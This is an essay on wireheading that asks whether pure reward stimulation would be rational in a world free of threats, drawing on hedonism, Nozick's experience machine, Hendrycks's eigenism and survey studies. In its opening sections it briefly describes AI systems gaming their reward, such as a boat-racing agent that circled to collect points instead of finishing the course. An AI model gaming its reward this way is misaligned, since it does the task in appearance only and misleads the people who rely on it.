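# Wireheading and whether it would be rational once external threats are gone

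## What wireheading is and why threats matter to it

Wireheading is the production of reward by acting directly on a reward system, without the activities or events that normally cause the reward. People usually feel good because they have done something such as eat, win a game or meet a friend. In the usual example of wireheading, an electrode stimulates the brain regions that respond to food and sex, and the person doesn't have to do anything else. Philosophers mostly use the idea to challenge the view that pleasure is all that matters in a life. Writers on large-scale risk treat it as a trap for whole societies, and AI researchers have borrowed the word for programs that get their reward without doing the intended task.

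The usual view is that wireheading is a failure, though some utilitarians have defended it. A common practical objection is that a being absorbed in pleasure cannot look after itself. Whether wireheading would still be a failure for a being or civilization that faces no threats depends a good deal on how one defines "wireheading", "good" and "rational".

### The word

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg credit its first use to Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" in *AIs could become reward junkies* (The Next Web, 2021). The magazine Galaxy first published the story in January 1969 as "The Organleggers", according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025). In the year 2123, a detective named Gil Hamilton identifies an old friend who has starved to death in an armchair, grinning. A cord runs from a small black cylinder on the dead man's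 head to a wall socket, according to AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page. The cylinder is called a "droud", and the narrator calls its user a "current addict".

Niven was drawing on experiments from the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pulled a lever to send current into their own brains. Alexey Turchin and a co-author, in an essay on wireheading and the decline of civilizations, trace the word to those experiments. Moynihan and Sandberg name the story in which the word first appeared, which makes their account more convincing.

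The term has since taken on broader meanings. The *Wireheading* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, gives a narrow sense, artificial stimulation of the brain for pleasure, and a wider one that covers any method of producing "counterfeit utility". Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, uses the term for any faking of reward signals, including through drugs. *Wireheading Done Right* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2016) applies "wirehead" to any being that has changed its reward architecture to be happy all the time. BLTC Research (1999), on a page since updated, complains that people conflate different stereotypes under the name, including the drugged citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the rat at its lever and the AI system that games its score.

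Some of these definitions already imply that wireheading is irrational. If wireheading means a good feeling that "fails to realize what we value", as the Alignment Forum defines it, then nobody could have good reason to choose it under any circumstances. The definition at the start of this section describes only a method, so it leaves open whether anything of value is lost.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

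A reward signal is the quantity in a brain or machine that reinforces behaviour, and it need not feel like anything. Moynihan and Sandberg, in The Next Web, describe an AI training on a boat-racing game in 2016. It earned reward for picking up items along the track, and it learned to skid in an endless circle collecting them instead of finishing the course. The reward signal alone explains this behaviour, whether or not the program enjoyed itself.

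Pleasure is a feeling, and in brains too the reward signal can occur without it. Neuroscientists now suspect that the lever-pulling rats may have craved the stimulation without enjoying it, so Tomasik writes that stimulation can produce pleasant sensations, cravings for more stimulation, or both. An electrode that produced only craving would be a bad choice on almost any view.

In a convincing simulation, unlike with a bare electrode, pleasure arises in the ordinary way, as a response to what seems to be going on. The Next Web article describes a 1975 philosophy paper with a thought experiment about warehouses of people in "pleasure helmets", and then a "super-pleasure helmet" that would also simulate any meaningful experience, from composing a symphony to meeting God. The best-known device of this kind is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any experiences they choose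 with no contact with the real world. A simulated life might include effort and boredom. A person with only an electrode need not believe anything false, and can know that he is sitting in a chair with a wire in his head. An objection to living under an illusion therefore applies to the simulation but not to the electrode, and the reverse is true of an objection to pleasure without content.

A person could also change her desires so that the world as it is satisfies them. Suppose a woman longs to be a concert pianist but lacks the talent, and takes a treatment after which she wants only to continue her work as a piano tuner. She now has what she wants. Her beliefs are true, she does useful work, and she may feel no more pleasure than before. Gómez-Emilsson's happy beings are similar, but he describes a change in how they feel, and a person whose feelings change can still want everything she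 wanted before.

One device might do all of this at once, which is partly why the confusion persists. *What's Wrong with Being a Wirehead?* (Cannon, 2013) describes a clearer case, in which direct stimulation gives intense pleasure indefinitely, without fatigue or satiety, and a computer adjusts the stimulation so that at each moment it is better than any conceivable alternative. The pleasure is real, and the case requires no simulation or new desires.

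### What is good for someone

A person has a final aim when she wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental aim when she wants it only because it leads to something else. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of a merely instrumental good. Defence is another. Few people want locks or armies for their own sake, and if burglary and war ended for good, the reason for having them would end too. Playing hockey, by contrast, can be a final aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) entry reports Joseph Butler's argument that a player who did not want to play for its own sake would get no benefit from playing. Perfect safety would not change the hockey player's reasons for playing. Many activities serve both kinds of aim. A doctor may treat the sick because illness is a threat and also because she loves the work.

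A person's well-being is what is ultimately good for her, which can differ from what is good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry notes that the serenity of a Vermeer is good but not good for the painting, and that a gift to charity may be morally good without settling whether it benefits the giver. Similarly, wireheading could be the best thing for the wirehead and still be wrong.

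Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families in 1984, and the division has become standard. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, one of several attempts to reclassify the theories, quotes his definitions but argues against his division.

Hedonism holds that how well a life goes for the one living it depends only on how much more pleasure than pain it contains. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, and Cannon's device does as well as anything could on both, as long as it doesn't shorten the user's life. Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo share no obvious sensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being, some philosophers therefore count any experience we want to continue as a pleasure. This definition is risky here because it would count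 a rat's stimulation as pleasure even if the rat only craved more current and didn't enjoy it.

According to desire theories, the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils his desires, so whether wireheading is good for him depends on what he wants. It is good for someone who wants pleasure above everything, but not for someone who wants to write a history of Portugal, even if the current stops her from minding. Parfit counts desires "throughout" a life, which suggests that the abandoned book still weighs against wireheading after she has stopped caring about it.

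According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Pleasure may also be on the list, in which case the wirehead has plenty of one good but lacks most of the others. The usual objection to these theories is that they are paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism argues that if a person's preferences rest on no false belief, it seems implausible to tell her that her welfare "really" lies elsewhere. A well-informed wirehead could raise the same objection.

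### Three senses of "rational"

People who ask whether a choice is rational may be asking whether it serves the chooser's aims, whatever those are. They may instead be asking whether it serves the chooser's own good, or what the chooser has most reason to do considering everything, including the claims of other people. Rational egoism is the doctrine that the chooser's own good is the only test, so that a person ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximizes her self-interest.

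A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades does what he most wants to do, so his act serves his aims, but it doesn't serve his own good, since he loses his life and gets nothing in return. Whether he had most reason to do it depends on how much the other lives count against his, though on most moral theories his act is at least praiseworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that discusses this case notes that if self-interest just means getting whatever one prefers, every deliberate act is self-interested, including the soldier's. Desire theories of well-being usually avoid this by counting only desires about oneself, though it is disputed which desires those are.

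Wireheading can reverse the soldier's result. If hedonism is true, a father who wants above all to bring up his daughter would benefit from the electrode, but accepting it would defeat that aim. People who agree on every fact about the device could still disagree about whether he would be rational to take it.

### If nothing threatens

The practical objection to wireheading is that people with access to strong enough stimulation would neglect their lives. Turchin and a co-author fear they would give up work, maintenance, reproduction and even the care of their own health. Fullness stops people from eating, but the stimulation produces no similar signal to stop. Tomasik calls wireheading evolutionarily maladaptive, and it plainly is, since wireheads would leave fewer descendants. But that is a weaker reason against it than it seems, because few people have the number of their descendants as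 a final aim.

Neglect should trouble a hedonist too. Niven's dead man had some weeks of bliss when he might have had decades of ordinary pleasures, and a long enough ordinary life would contain more pleasure in total. But this objection is instrumental, because it concerns what neglect leads to. Would it still apply if machines fed the wirehead, exercised his body and repaired the electrode, and nothing outside could harm him?

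The online essay *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* describes a negative first reaction to wireheading, but suggests that we may discount the pleasure of drugs only because drugs tend to make lives worse overall, not because the pleasure itself is inferior. If so, the case against wireheading disappears once its harms are removed. Otherwise, the objection must be to the state itself or to abandoning one's present aims to enter it, and a secure supply of food and protection from danger would not answer either objection.

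A wirehead who is safe from threats still has the same obligations to other people, unless he is an egoist. An egoist has reason to keep promises because people might otherwise refuse to help him or might attack him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he loses that reason when dealing with people who can't help or hurt him. No one could help or hurt a completely safe wirehead, so an egoist in that position would have no such reason to keep any promise. But someone who thinks he should save a drowning stranger, even one who can do nothing for him, has as much reason to stay alert as before.

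The assumption that nothing threatens the wirehead is also a large one. An external threat is anything outside the agent that could end or spoil its state, and these threats differ. Earthquakes and epidemics are not timed to exploit a victim's inattention, so good engineering can protect against them to a large extent. A competitor that wants the same land or energy may ruin the wirehead without having any interest in him. An adversarial threat comes from an adversary that can look for weaknesses and exploit them, and a person who notices nothing is an obvious target. Niven's plot depends on this kind of threat. Hamilton doubts that his friend would have chosen such a death, and the alternative is that someone addicted him to the current and left him unable to escape.

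The argument depends on a secure end-state, in which the agent can't reduce any remaining external threat by acting. This condition is weaker than perfect safety because it allows for threats the agent can't affect. A wirehead who could do nothing about the eventual death of the stars, for example, would gain nothing by staying alert to it.

A single person can come close to that condition by relying on others. His inattention does him little harm as long as farmers, nurses and police are willing to keep working. A civilization that wireheads as a whole can rely only on its machines. Moynihan and Sandberg's history in The Next Web includes Herbert W. Franke's novel *The Orchid Cage* (1963), in which machines built to maximize human happiness remove every organ they consider unnecessary until only pleasure centres survive. It also includes the Victorian biologist Ray Lankester, who feared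 that comfortable humans might end up like *Sacculina*, a barnacle that loses its head and limbs once a host provides for it. Such a creature is well adapted while the host lives, but it cannot grow its limbs back in time if the host dies.

It is also unclear what would make the choice rational for a civilization. Philosophers dispute whether a group can have well-being at all. If it cannot, "good for the civilization" must mean good for its members, who will want different things. A civilization may also never make the choice collectively. In the decline that Turchin and the co-author describe, knowledge of the technique spreads and people take it up one at a time, each for private reasons, while births and maintenance decline in the society that had kept them safe.

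## The case for wireheading in a secure world

A wirehead neglects his own safety, but this does him no harm if nothing threatens him. A being in a secure end-state might therefore have good reason to accept the electrode. People have argued this informally online for years, but philosophers have no standard statement of the argument, so the version below is a reconstruction. Each of its four premises has supporters, though none of the philosophers discussed here states them all.

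1. Only felt pleasure is good for the one who has it, and only pain is bad.
2. Direct stimulation gives more pleasure than any activity does.
3. Apart from the pleasure of doing it, an activity is worth doing only to secure future pleasure or to prevent its loss.
4. In a secure end-state, nothing remains to secure.

Therefore, in a secure end-state, wireheading is rational.

Suppose a man grows vegetables, partly because he enjoys gardening and partly because the food keeps him alive to enjoy other things. Brain stimulation would give him more enjoyment than gardening does, and in a secure world he would have food whether he gardened or not. If only pleasure is good for him, he loses nothing by giving up gardening for stimulation.

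The premises show at most that wireheading is best for the gardener. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, distinguishes that kind of claim from "rational hedonism", the view that pleasure is the only thing anyone has reason to pursue. To conclude that wireheading is rational for him, a defender of the argument has to add either egoism or the utilitarian view that everyone's pleasure counts equally. Egoists and utilitarians would give him very different advice as long as anyone else is suffering.

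### Whether only pleasure is good

Premise 1 states hedonism about well-being. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Roger Crisp takes hedonism to include the claim that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. If that claim is true, an hour of pleasure from an electrode is worth exactly as much to the person as an equally pleasant hour with a friend.

Hedonism was unpopular for most of the last century, but it has been gaining supporters. Broi's *Une défense de l'hédonisme axiologique* lists eight philosophers writing in English who have contributed to this revival since 1990. One of them, Moen (2016), argues in *An Argument for Hedonism* first that pleasure is good in itself and pain bad in itself, and then that nothing else is good or bad in itself. Most people would accept the first claim, since someone with a toothache hardly needs a further reason to want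 it to stop.

The harder step is to show that nothing but pleasure is good in itself. Moen argues that the other things philosophers have proposed are valuable only as means to pleasure. His earlier thesis, *Because it feels good* (2012), notes that knowledge, freedom and virtue all tend to make people's lives more pleasant, and that nobody considers counting roof tiles, which brings little pleasure, a basic good. A hedonist can easily explain this pattern, while someone who believes in several independent goods seems to face a coincidence. But people may enjoy learning things partly because they already think knowledge is worth having, which would also explain the link with pleasure.

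Bramble (2016) defends hedonism by appealing to the principle that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience. Suppose a flood destroys a painter's early canvases in a distant warehouse and she never hears of it. It is hard to say how her life has become worse for her if every moment feels just as it would have, though many people feel sorry for her. Similarly, a wirehead may have lost his friends and his work, but he never experiences the loss. On Bramble's principle, the loss can harm him only by reducing his pleasure, and the electrode gives him more pleasure than he loses.

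A further argument for hedonism, in Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, starts from which ways of forming moral beliefs reliably lead to truth. Sinhababu thinks introspection is a reliable way to learn what an experience is like. We learn this way that sounds have volume and, he thinks, that pleasure is good, but we cannot learn this way that friendship or knowledge is good. Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, thinks arguments from this kind of direct access are bad. If the goodness of pleasure is something over and above the feeling, a person could know the feeling perfectly well without perceiving its goodness. If the goodness just is the feeling, the hedonist still has to show that "good" applies to nothing else.

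Opponents of hedonism often point out that people want things besides pleasure. Silverstein replies that wanting something doesn't make it good for you, and he imagines a world in which tobacco companies have added a powerfully addictive chemical to cigarettes. Almost everyone there wants to smoke for its own sake. They don't enjoy smoking, they neglect everything else, and they turn down a cure because they no longer care about being happy. Smoking hardly seems good for these people, however much they want it. The example is a problem for anyone who infers what is good for people directly from what they want, but much less of a problem for someone who thinks that friendship is good and smoking is not, since she can agree with Silverstein about the smokers.

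The case for wireheading may not depend on strict hedonism. A reader of Crisp's essay asked what knowledge could be valuable enough to outweigh a severe migraine, and couldn't think of any. If other goods exist but pleasure and pain always outweigh them, a person offered enough pleasure should still choose wireheading. The migraine example favours this argument, though, because it involves pain. Many people who would give up all the algebra they know to end a migraine would not give it up to make a pleasant afternoon more pleasant, and a person already living comfortably in a secure world faces something closer to the second choice.

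### Whether stimulation could beat every activity

An activity gives pleasure by causing changes in the brain. A device that caused the same changes directly would give the same pleasure, and it could keep doing so after a concert would have ended or a meal would have left the person full. So if the technology is good enough, it seems no activity could remain more pleasurable than using the device.

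Some pleasures seem to require more than an electrode could supply. The pleasure of following a proof depends on understanding the proof, so a device could reproduce it exactly only by supplying the thoughts as well, which would make the device more like the experience machine. Tännsjö (2007), in *Narrow Hedonism*, holds that pleasure is a matter of how things feel to the creature that has it, and that a hedonist cannot consistently rank some pleasures as "higher" than others. If he is right, the device only has to give the mathematician a greater amount of some other pleasure, rather than copy the one she gets from the proof.

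The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view, that pleasure is an attitude such as liking what is happening. On that view, the device would have to make its user like something, though she might like only the sensation itself.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, observed that people who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it. A scholar, for example, enjoys her studies most when she is too curious to think about herself. Silverstein agrees but thinks the experience machine is a rare exception, in which a person who thinks only of her own happiness will get it. An electrode is also an exception, because the current works whatever its user is thinking about.

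Jessica Taylor's student essay *Wireheading: Towards a Consumer Market?* (2012) compares stimulation with ordinary sources of happiness in more practical terms. People tend to get used to changes in their lives and return to a default level of happiness, their "set point". The pleasure of a new possession soon fades. Holidays do somewhat better if people space them out, and most drugs lose their effect as the body adapts. Taylor suggests thinking of constant stimulation as raising the set point itself. The user would still be happier eating a good meal than stubbing a toe, but she would be happier than before in both cases. Taylor reports that no one had seen tolerance to such stimulation, but her evidence comes largely from a popular book and press reports about a small number of patients. This is little evidence that stimulation would keep working for a lifetime, let alone that it would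 beat every activity.

Taylor's ethical argument is stronger. Doctors treat depressed people to raise them to a normal level of happiness, and almost everyone approves. She asks why it would be wrong to raise a person from the normal level to a higher one. What counts as normal is fairly arbitrary, and she imagines a group of depressed cynics sneering at the false happiness of the majority.

Taylor also considers the view that happiness is valuable only when it is about something worthwhile. On that view, happiness is like money, which has no value of its own but guides people towards things that do. She answers that eating candy would be worth nothing without the pleasure, yet people knowingly give up some of their money and health for it. This is good evidence that people value pleasure for itself, but not that they value nothing else. Taylor doesn't claim that they do, and thinks only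 "the most resolute hedonist" would say that happiness is all that matters.

Taylor expects a wirehead to become more active. She compares moderate stimulation to hypomania, a mild form of mania in which people are often unusually energetic and creative, and asks of happiness and achievement, "why not more of both?" She would let users adjust the current with a slider, up to a maximum. Users who wanted a higher maximum might first have to spend some time without the device, so that they would make the decision unstimulated. If Taylor is right, a secure person could have much more pleasure and still keep her garden. A defender of full wireheading would then have to show that the greatest pleasure leaves no room for activity, and that the difference between great pleasure and the greatest is worth everything the person would give up.

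### What activity is for

*Précis of The Feeling of Value* treats cake as good only for the pleasure it leads to. According to premise 3, the same is true of friendship and scientific research. People who have spent their lives on research don't usually think of it this way, so a hedonist needs to explain why they seem to want it for its own sake.

Silverstein argues, following the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, that people come to want for its own sake whatever has regularly made them happy. A student takes up philosophy because she enjoys it. After some years she wants to do it for its own sake, and she would continue for a while, though not forever, if the enjoyment stopped. Silverstein thinks we become attached to reality in the same way, because we repeatedly find that being deceived leads to suffering. (Others say that evolution gave us a bias against wireheading.) In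 a secure world with a reliable device, losing touch with reality would not lead to suffering, so the attachment would be a habit that no longer served a purpose.

Silverstein allows that happiness may not be the source of every desire and says he needs it only to be a large part of the explanation. But that is not enough to support his later argument that all our desires point towards happiness and that only hedonism can explain why.

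The origin of a desire also probably doesn't settle the value of its object. Hedonists have good reason to agree, because pleasure has an origin too. Animals that enjoyed food and sex left more descendants, but hedonists don't conclude that pleasure is good only as a means to having descendants. Moen insists in his thesis that an evolutionary explanation of pleasure leaves its value intact. Similarly, pleasure may have taught a musician to care about music, but it doesn't follow that pleasure is the only thing she now has reason to care about.

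Security weakens some objections to wireheading. People want strength, money and practical knowledge largely because these help them do what they want, and a false sense of having them is dangerous. A man who wrongly feels strong may start a fight and lose it. In a secure world there would be no fights, so the false feeling would do him no harm. But a historian who wants to know why a city fell a thousand years ago isn't trying to protect herself, so security gives her no reason to settle for feeling as if she knew.

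Premise 4 also needs more than the absence of threats, because a safe situation might still be improved. Suppose an egoist expects to live for another thousand years, and a year of engineering would double the pleasure his electrode gives. He should do the engineering before he wireheads, even though nothing threatens him. If he wireheads first, he will be too contented to notice what he is missing or look for anything better. The premise holds only if nothing he could do would protect or increase his future pleasure, perhaps because machines will do the research as well as he could.

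The wirehead's electrode might also fail, or his brain might adapt to it. Either could end his pleasure even without external threats. Nozick told his readers to ignore the question of who would service the experience machines if everyone used them. Another reader of Crisp's essay replied that this is the central question, because without servicing "we would all die". The reply is unfair to Nozick, who was asking what people value and could set maintenance aside. But anyone who argues that wireheading is rational because the wirehead is secure has to account for maintenance.

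### One safe person and everyone else

An egoist needs only his own safety, so a famine in another country gives him no reason to stay active if the people starving there cannot endanger him.

A utilitarian has to wait much longer than an egoist to plug in. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, argues that each of us has as much basic reason to promote other people's pleasure as our own. While anyone she could help is suffering, a utilitarian still has reason not to plug in, however safe she is herself. Nozick saw that people might refuse his machine out of duty to others, so he supposed that everyone else could use one too, provided by friendly beings from another galaxy. Silverstein agrees that this removes the duty, at least if hedonism is true, because no one could then give other people anything that the machines didn't already give them. A utilitarian needs an arrangement of this kind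 before she can plug in.

Marta, a hypothetical nurse, lives in complete safety and has a wireheading device that only she can use. Ordinary life gives her 10 units of pleasure a year, and the device would give her 100. Across the border, 200 people have a painful illness. If she keeps working, she spares each of them 5 units of suffering a year, and nobody else will treat them if she stops.

An egoist in her place would plug in and gain 90 units a year. A utilitarian would keep working, because the 1,000 units of suffering she prevents outweigh the 90 she gives up. But if another nurse or a machine would treat the patients just as well, her work makes no difference to them, and the utilitarian can plug in too.

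Suppose the device is far more powerful and would give Marta 5,000 units a year more than ordinary life. She would then gain more than her patients would lose, and a utilitarian who counted only the total would tell her to abandon them. Many people find that hard to accept, and some take it as a reason to reject utilitarianism. But suppose other people can use the device too, and Marta could fit it to her 200 patients in a year, with each gaining about 5,000 units a year. She would give up 5,000 units by waiting a year to use it herself, and her patients would together gain about a million units in each year that followed. When people can share the device, a more powerful one gives a utilitarian more reason to stay at work until everyone has one.

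Taylor's moderate stimulation would suit Marta better than either extreme. If a little current made her happier without making her a worse nurse, both the egoist and the utilitarian would tell her to use it now. The utilitarian would object only if the current were strong enough to interfere with her work.

A utilitarian may still have work to do after everyone is safe and happy. Rachels argues that the pleasure of potential people matters too. On that view, an uninhabited planet is a missed opportunity, because someone could use its energy to support more happy minds. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total pleasure would keep building such minds until the usable energy ran out. She might not build human beings at all, since a simpler mind could probably produce the same pleasure with less energy. A utilitarian who wants the highest average pleasure might prefer a few extremely happy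 minds. One who cares only about people who will exist anyway could stop once those people were well provided for. For the utilitarian who wants the greatest total, the time for everyone to wirehead might come millions of years after the last threat had gone, unless machines could do the building without her.

### Where rival views disagree

Objective-list theorists reject premise 1, that only pleasure is good for whoever has it. Desire theorists also reject it, except in the case of a person who wants only pleasure.

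Premise 2 is that stimulation gives more pleasure than any activity. Anyone who suspects that electrodes cause craving instead of enjoyment would find this hard to accept. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were of a higher kind than others, and his followers can say that stimulation would give a lot of pleasure, but not the best kind. Tännsjö replies that anyone who says this has stopped being a hedonist. David Pearce, who wants to make everyone much happier while keeping them active, can deny that a wirehead would get more pleasure than an active person with a better brain.

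People who judge a choice by the chooser's present aims reject premise 3, that activity is otherwise worthwhile only for the sake of future pleasure. They think a historian has reason to finish her book because she wants to. Tomasik suggests that a sufficiently intelligent agent might similarly avoid wireheading because it would realize that faking its reward would leave its current goals less satisfied.

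A utilitarian might accept the first three premises but say premise 4 is false for now, because she can still help others even if she has nothing left to secure for herself. Those who think rivals and accidents will always be possible reject it altogether.

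## The case that pleasure is not all that matters

Many philosophers reject premise 1 of the case for wireheading, the claim that only felt pleasure is good for a person. They think that other things, such as friendship and knowledge, are also good for a person in themselves. If they are right, having no friends and learning nothing is as bad for a wirehead in a secure world as in a dangerous one.

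For a long time, most philosophers who denied that pleasure is all that matters relied on one argument, Robert Nozick's experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) lists twenty-eight authors who wrote as if it settled the matter. Since about 2010, researchers have tested the argument on students and other volunteers. The results are mixed, partly because some people who refuse the machine are worried about threats.

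### Nozick's machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick supposes that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that, while floating in a tank, she would think and feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, leaving the tank briefly between choices. While inside, she would believe that everything was really happening.

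Nozick's original experience machine let people out every two years. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he changed the offer to a single choice for the rest of one's life. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, prefers this version because the breaks distract people. In Weijers's survey, 9% of those who refused the earlier offer said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", a complaint that a hedonist could also make.

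Nozick expected his readers to refuse. Weijers and Vanessa Schouten have turned the refusal into an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The machine would give a person better experiences than real life would.
2. Most reasonable people would still choose real life, even after setting aside their duties to others.
3. So contact with reality matters to most reasonable people for its own sake.
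4. Whatever matters to most reasonable people for its own sake is good for people in itself.
5. So contact with reality is good in itself, and hedonism about well-being is false.

Buscicchi rejects step 4, since most people might care about something that isn't good for them. He thinks a more cautious version is better, in which the best explanation of the refusals is that reality matters to people, and the best explanation of that is that reality is good. But if fear of change explained the refusals equally well, they would be weak evidence of what is good.

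Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. The first is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. For example, a man who wants to raise a daughter wants her to exist. The second is that we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't brave, kind or clever. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". The third is that the machine limits its user to "a world no deeper or more important than that which people can construct". He thought religious people and enthusiasts for psychedelic drugs both want to reach something deeper.

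The last reason is the weakest. Someone who doesn't believe in a deeper reality has no reason to miss it, and Buscicchi cites David Chalmers's view that a virtual world may be a real one that runs on physical processes. The other two reasons are harder to dismiss, and neither involves danger.

Nozick then imagined a machine that would turn its user into any sort of person she liked, and another that would produce any result she wanted in the world. He thought we would also be reluctant to let these machines live our lives for us. The second machine resembles a secure world in which other machines grow the food and cure the diseases, because the results would be real but nobody living there would have achieved them.

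### Why the electrode is harder to defend

Crisp thinks the experience machine has distracted philosophers from the main question, which is what besides pleasure is good for people. He imagines a more sophisticated machine that connects all its users to one virtual world, where they make choices and have relationships with each other. Climbing the virtual Kilimanjaro would take as much planning and skill as climbing the real one, with comparable risks. If friendship and achievement are good, people could apparently have both inside the machine. He concludes that we should worry much less about whether the world where these things occur is virtual.

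Bare wireheading provides none of these things. Even in Nozick's solitary machine, a user seems to have friends and write novels, and her days vary. A wirehead has no virtual world and no company, real or simulated. So a person could consistently accept Crisp's shared machine and refuse wireheading.

Wireheading is a better test of hedonism than Nozick's experience machine because the electrode provides only pleasure. The machine can simulate a life of love and discovery, which may seem attractive partly because of the love and discovery, even though they are fake. A hedonist who defends such a life can benefit from that appeal without noticing. To defend wireheading, a hedonist has to say that pleasure alone is enough.

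Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues against reducing value to pleasure, and his argument applies directly to the electrode. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls meeting a futurist who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them. The futurist replied that research couldn't compete because the pills would be so much more fun. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to make sure he never tried one. He values discovery itself as well as the joy it brings.

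Yudkowsky argues more generally that human value has many parts, and that a future missing just one of them could lose nearly all its value. *Value Is Fragile* (2009) gives the example of boredom. A civilization that kept most human values but lost our desire for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky thinks this future would be close to worthless. Wireheading is at least as bad by his standard, because it also lacks discovery and other people.

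A hedonist will reply that the wirehead isn't bored, so he has nothing to complain about. But people may want variety for two reasons. One tourist tries every restaurant in town just to find the best one, then eats there every night. Another wants to try different food, and would go on doing so even if she knew which restaurant was best. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) makes a similar distinction between exploring as a means and wanting novelty for itself. A secure world might take away the first tourist's reason to explore, since nothing better would be left to find and the best restaurant would never close, but the second tourist would still have hers.

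Suppose a drug let you watch the same excellent film every evening with as much delight as the first time. I expect many people would hesitate to take it, even if it had no side effects.

A convinced hedonist can say that they are mistaken, and the example doesn't prove otherwise. Yudkowsky is also asking what a future should contain, which is a broader question than what is good for an individual. Someone could agree that the future should contain discoveries without believing that each discovery makes the discoverer better off. His examples mainly show how much a person would have to stop caring about before premise 1 seemed obvious to her.

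### Whose pleasure it would be

Hendrycks (2026) offers a different objection in *Eigenism*, a paper mainly about artificial minds. Even if pleasure is good, it may not be good for the person who chose it if the choice turns her into somebody else. Someone who plugs into Nozick's machine gives up the projects and relationships that made her who she was, and Hendrycks thinks the pleasure goes to a "near-stranger". He says the same about wireheading.

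Hendrycks treats identity as a matter of degree. To decide how good an outcome is from an agent's point of view, he multiplies each being's well-being, *w*, by its connectedness to the agent, *c*, and adds up the results:

S = Σ c × w

Connectedness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of an agent's pattern, including her memories, values and relationships, a being carries. An egoist gives herself a 1 and everyone else a 0, and a utilitarian gives everyone a 1. Hendrycks thinks the right scores lie between these extremes, so a woman's husband counts for more with her than a stranger does, and her future self counts for less as it becomes less like her.

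To illustrate, suppose Ines can expect 10 units of pleasure next year from ordinary life or 100 from an electrode, and she multiplies each by her connectedness to next year's self. With ordinary life, her connectedness is 0.9, so the 10 units are worth 9 to her. If wireheading would reduce her connectedness to 0.05, its 100 units are worth only 5, and she should refuse. But if her connectedness would fall only to 0.2, they are worth 20, and she should accept. She should also accept at 0.05 if the device gave her 1,000 units. Hendrycks says that a person may rationally accept some loss of connectedness for a large enough gain. His view therefore makes wireheading less attractive to Ines but can't rule it out.

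It is also doubtful that connectedness would fall so far. Other philosophers have worried about identity because Nozick's machine requires memory loss. Christopher Belshaw, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, points out that an ordinary person would think it odd to find herself rushing up mountains and rivalling Proust. To keep her from noticing, the machine would have to change much of her mind. A wirehead can keep all his memories, though he stops using most of them. Hendrycks can reply that a person's identity depends on what she does with her memories. But a monk who spends a month in silent meditation isn't a near-stranger when he comes home, and a wirehead who could switch off the current and resume his old life seems to be in a similar position.

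Suppose the electrode instead caused agony as absorbing as a wirehead's pleasure. If absorption makes someone a near-stranger, Ines should be fairly calm about this, because at a connectedness of 0.05 she would count only a twentieth of the pain. I doubt that anyone would find this comforting. Bernard Williams argued in 1970 that people would still dread torture if they knew they would lose their memories before it started. If Ines would dread the pain as her own, it is hard to see why she wouldn't count the pleasure as hers too.

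The objection may work better for a whole civilization. In Hendrycks's measure of connectedness, beings that carry the same information share the credit for it, so a billion nearly identical minds add much less than a billion different ones. He uses this to explain what is wrong with Friedrich Nietzsche's "Last Men", who are safe, satisfied and interchangeable. A population of wireheads who all felt the same thing would be an even clearer case. But this conclusion follows from penalizing repetition, and Hendrycks says there may be better measures. Utilitarians, who count each person's pleasure in full, would see no reason for the penalty.

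### What people choose

Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 experience machine scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter description, in which the machine would make the experiences of the rest of your life "almost exclusively pleasurable" while you floated in a tank without knowing it. In their study, 71% refused to use the machine.

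Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in a machine. In the wording that *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, someone tells them, "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." They can either stay and forget the conversation or return to real life. A third of the students learned nothing about their real lives, a third learned that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the rest learned that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

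Only 3 of the 24 participants who were told they were really prisoners, about 13%, chose reality. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose it, as did 50% of those told they were really artists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13% figure as if it applied to reversed machines in general, but it comes from the prison version alone. Nozick had told readers not to compare the machine with dire alternatives, and a prison is surely one, so the other two versions are more informative.

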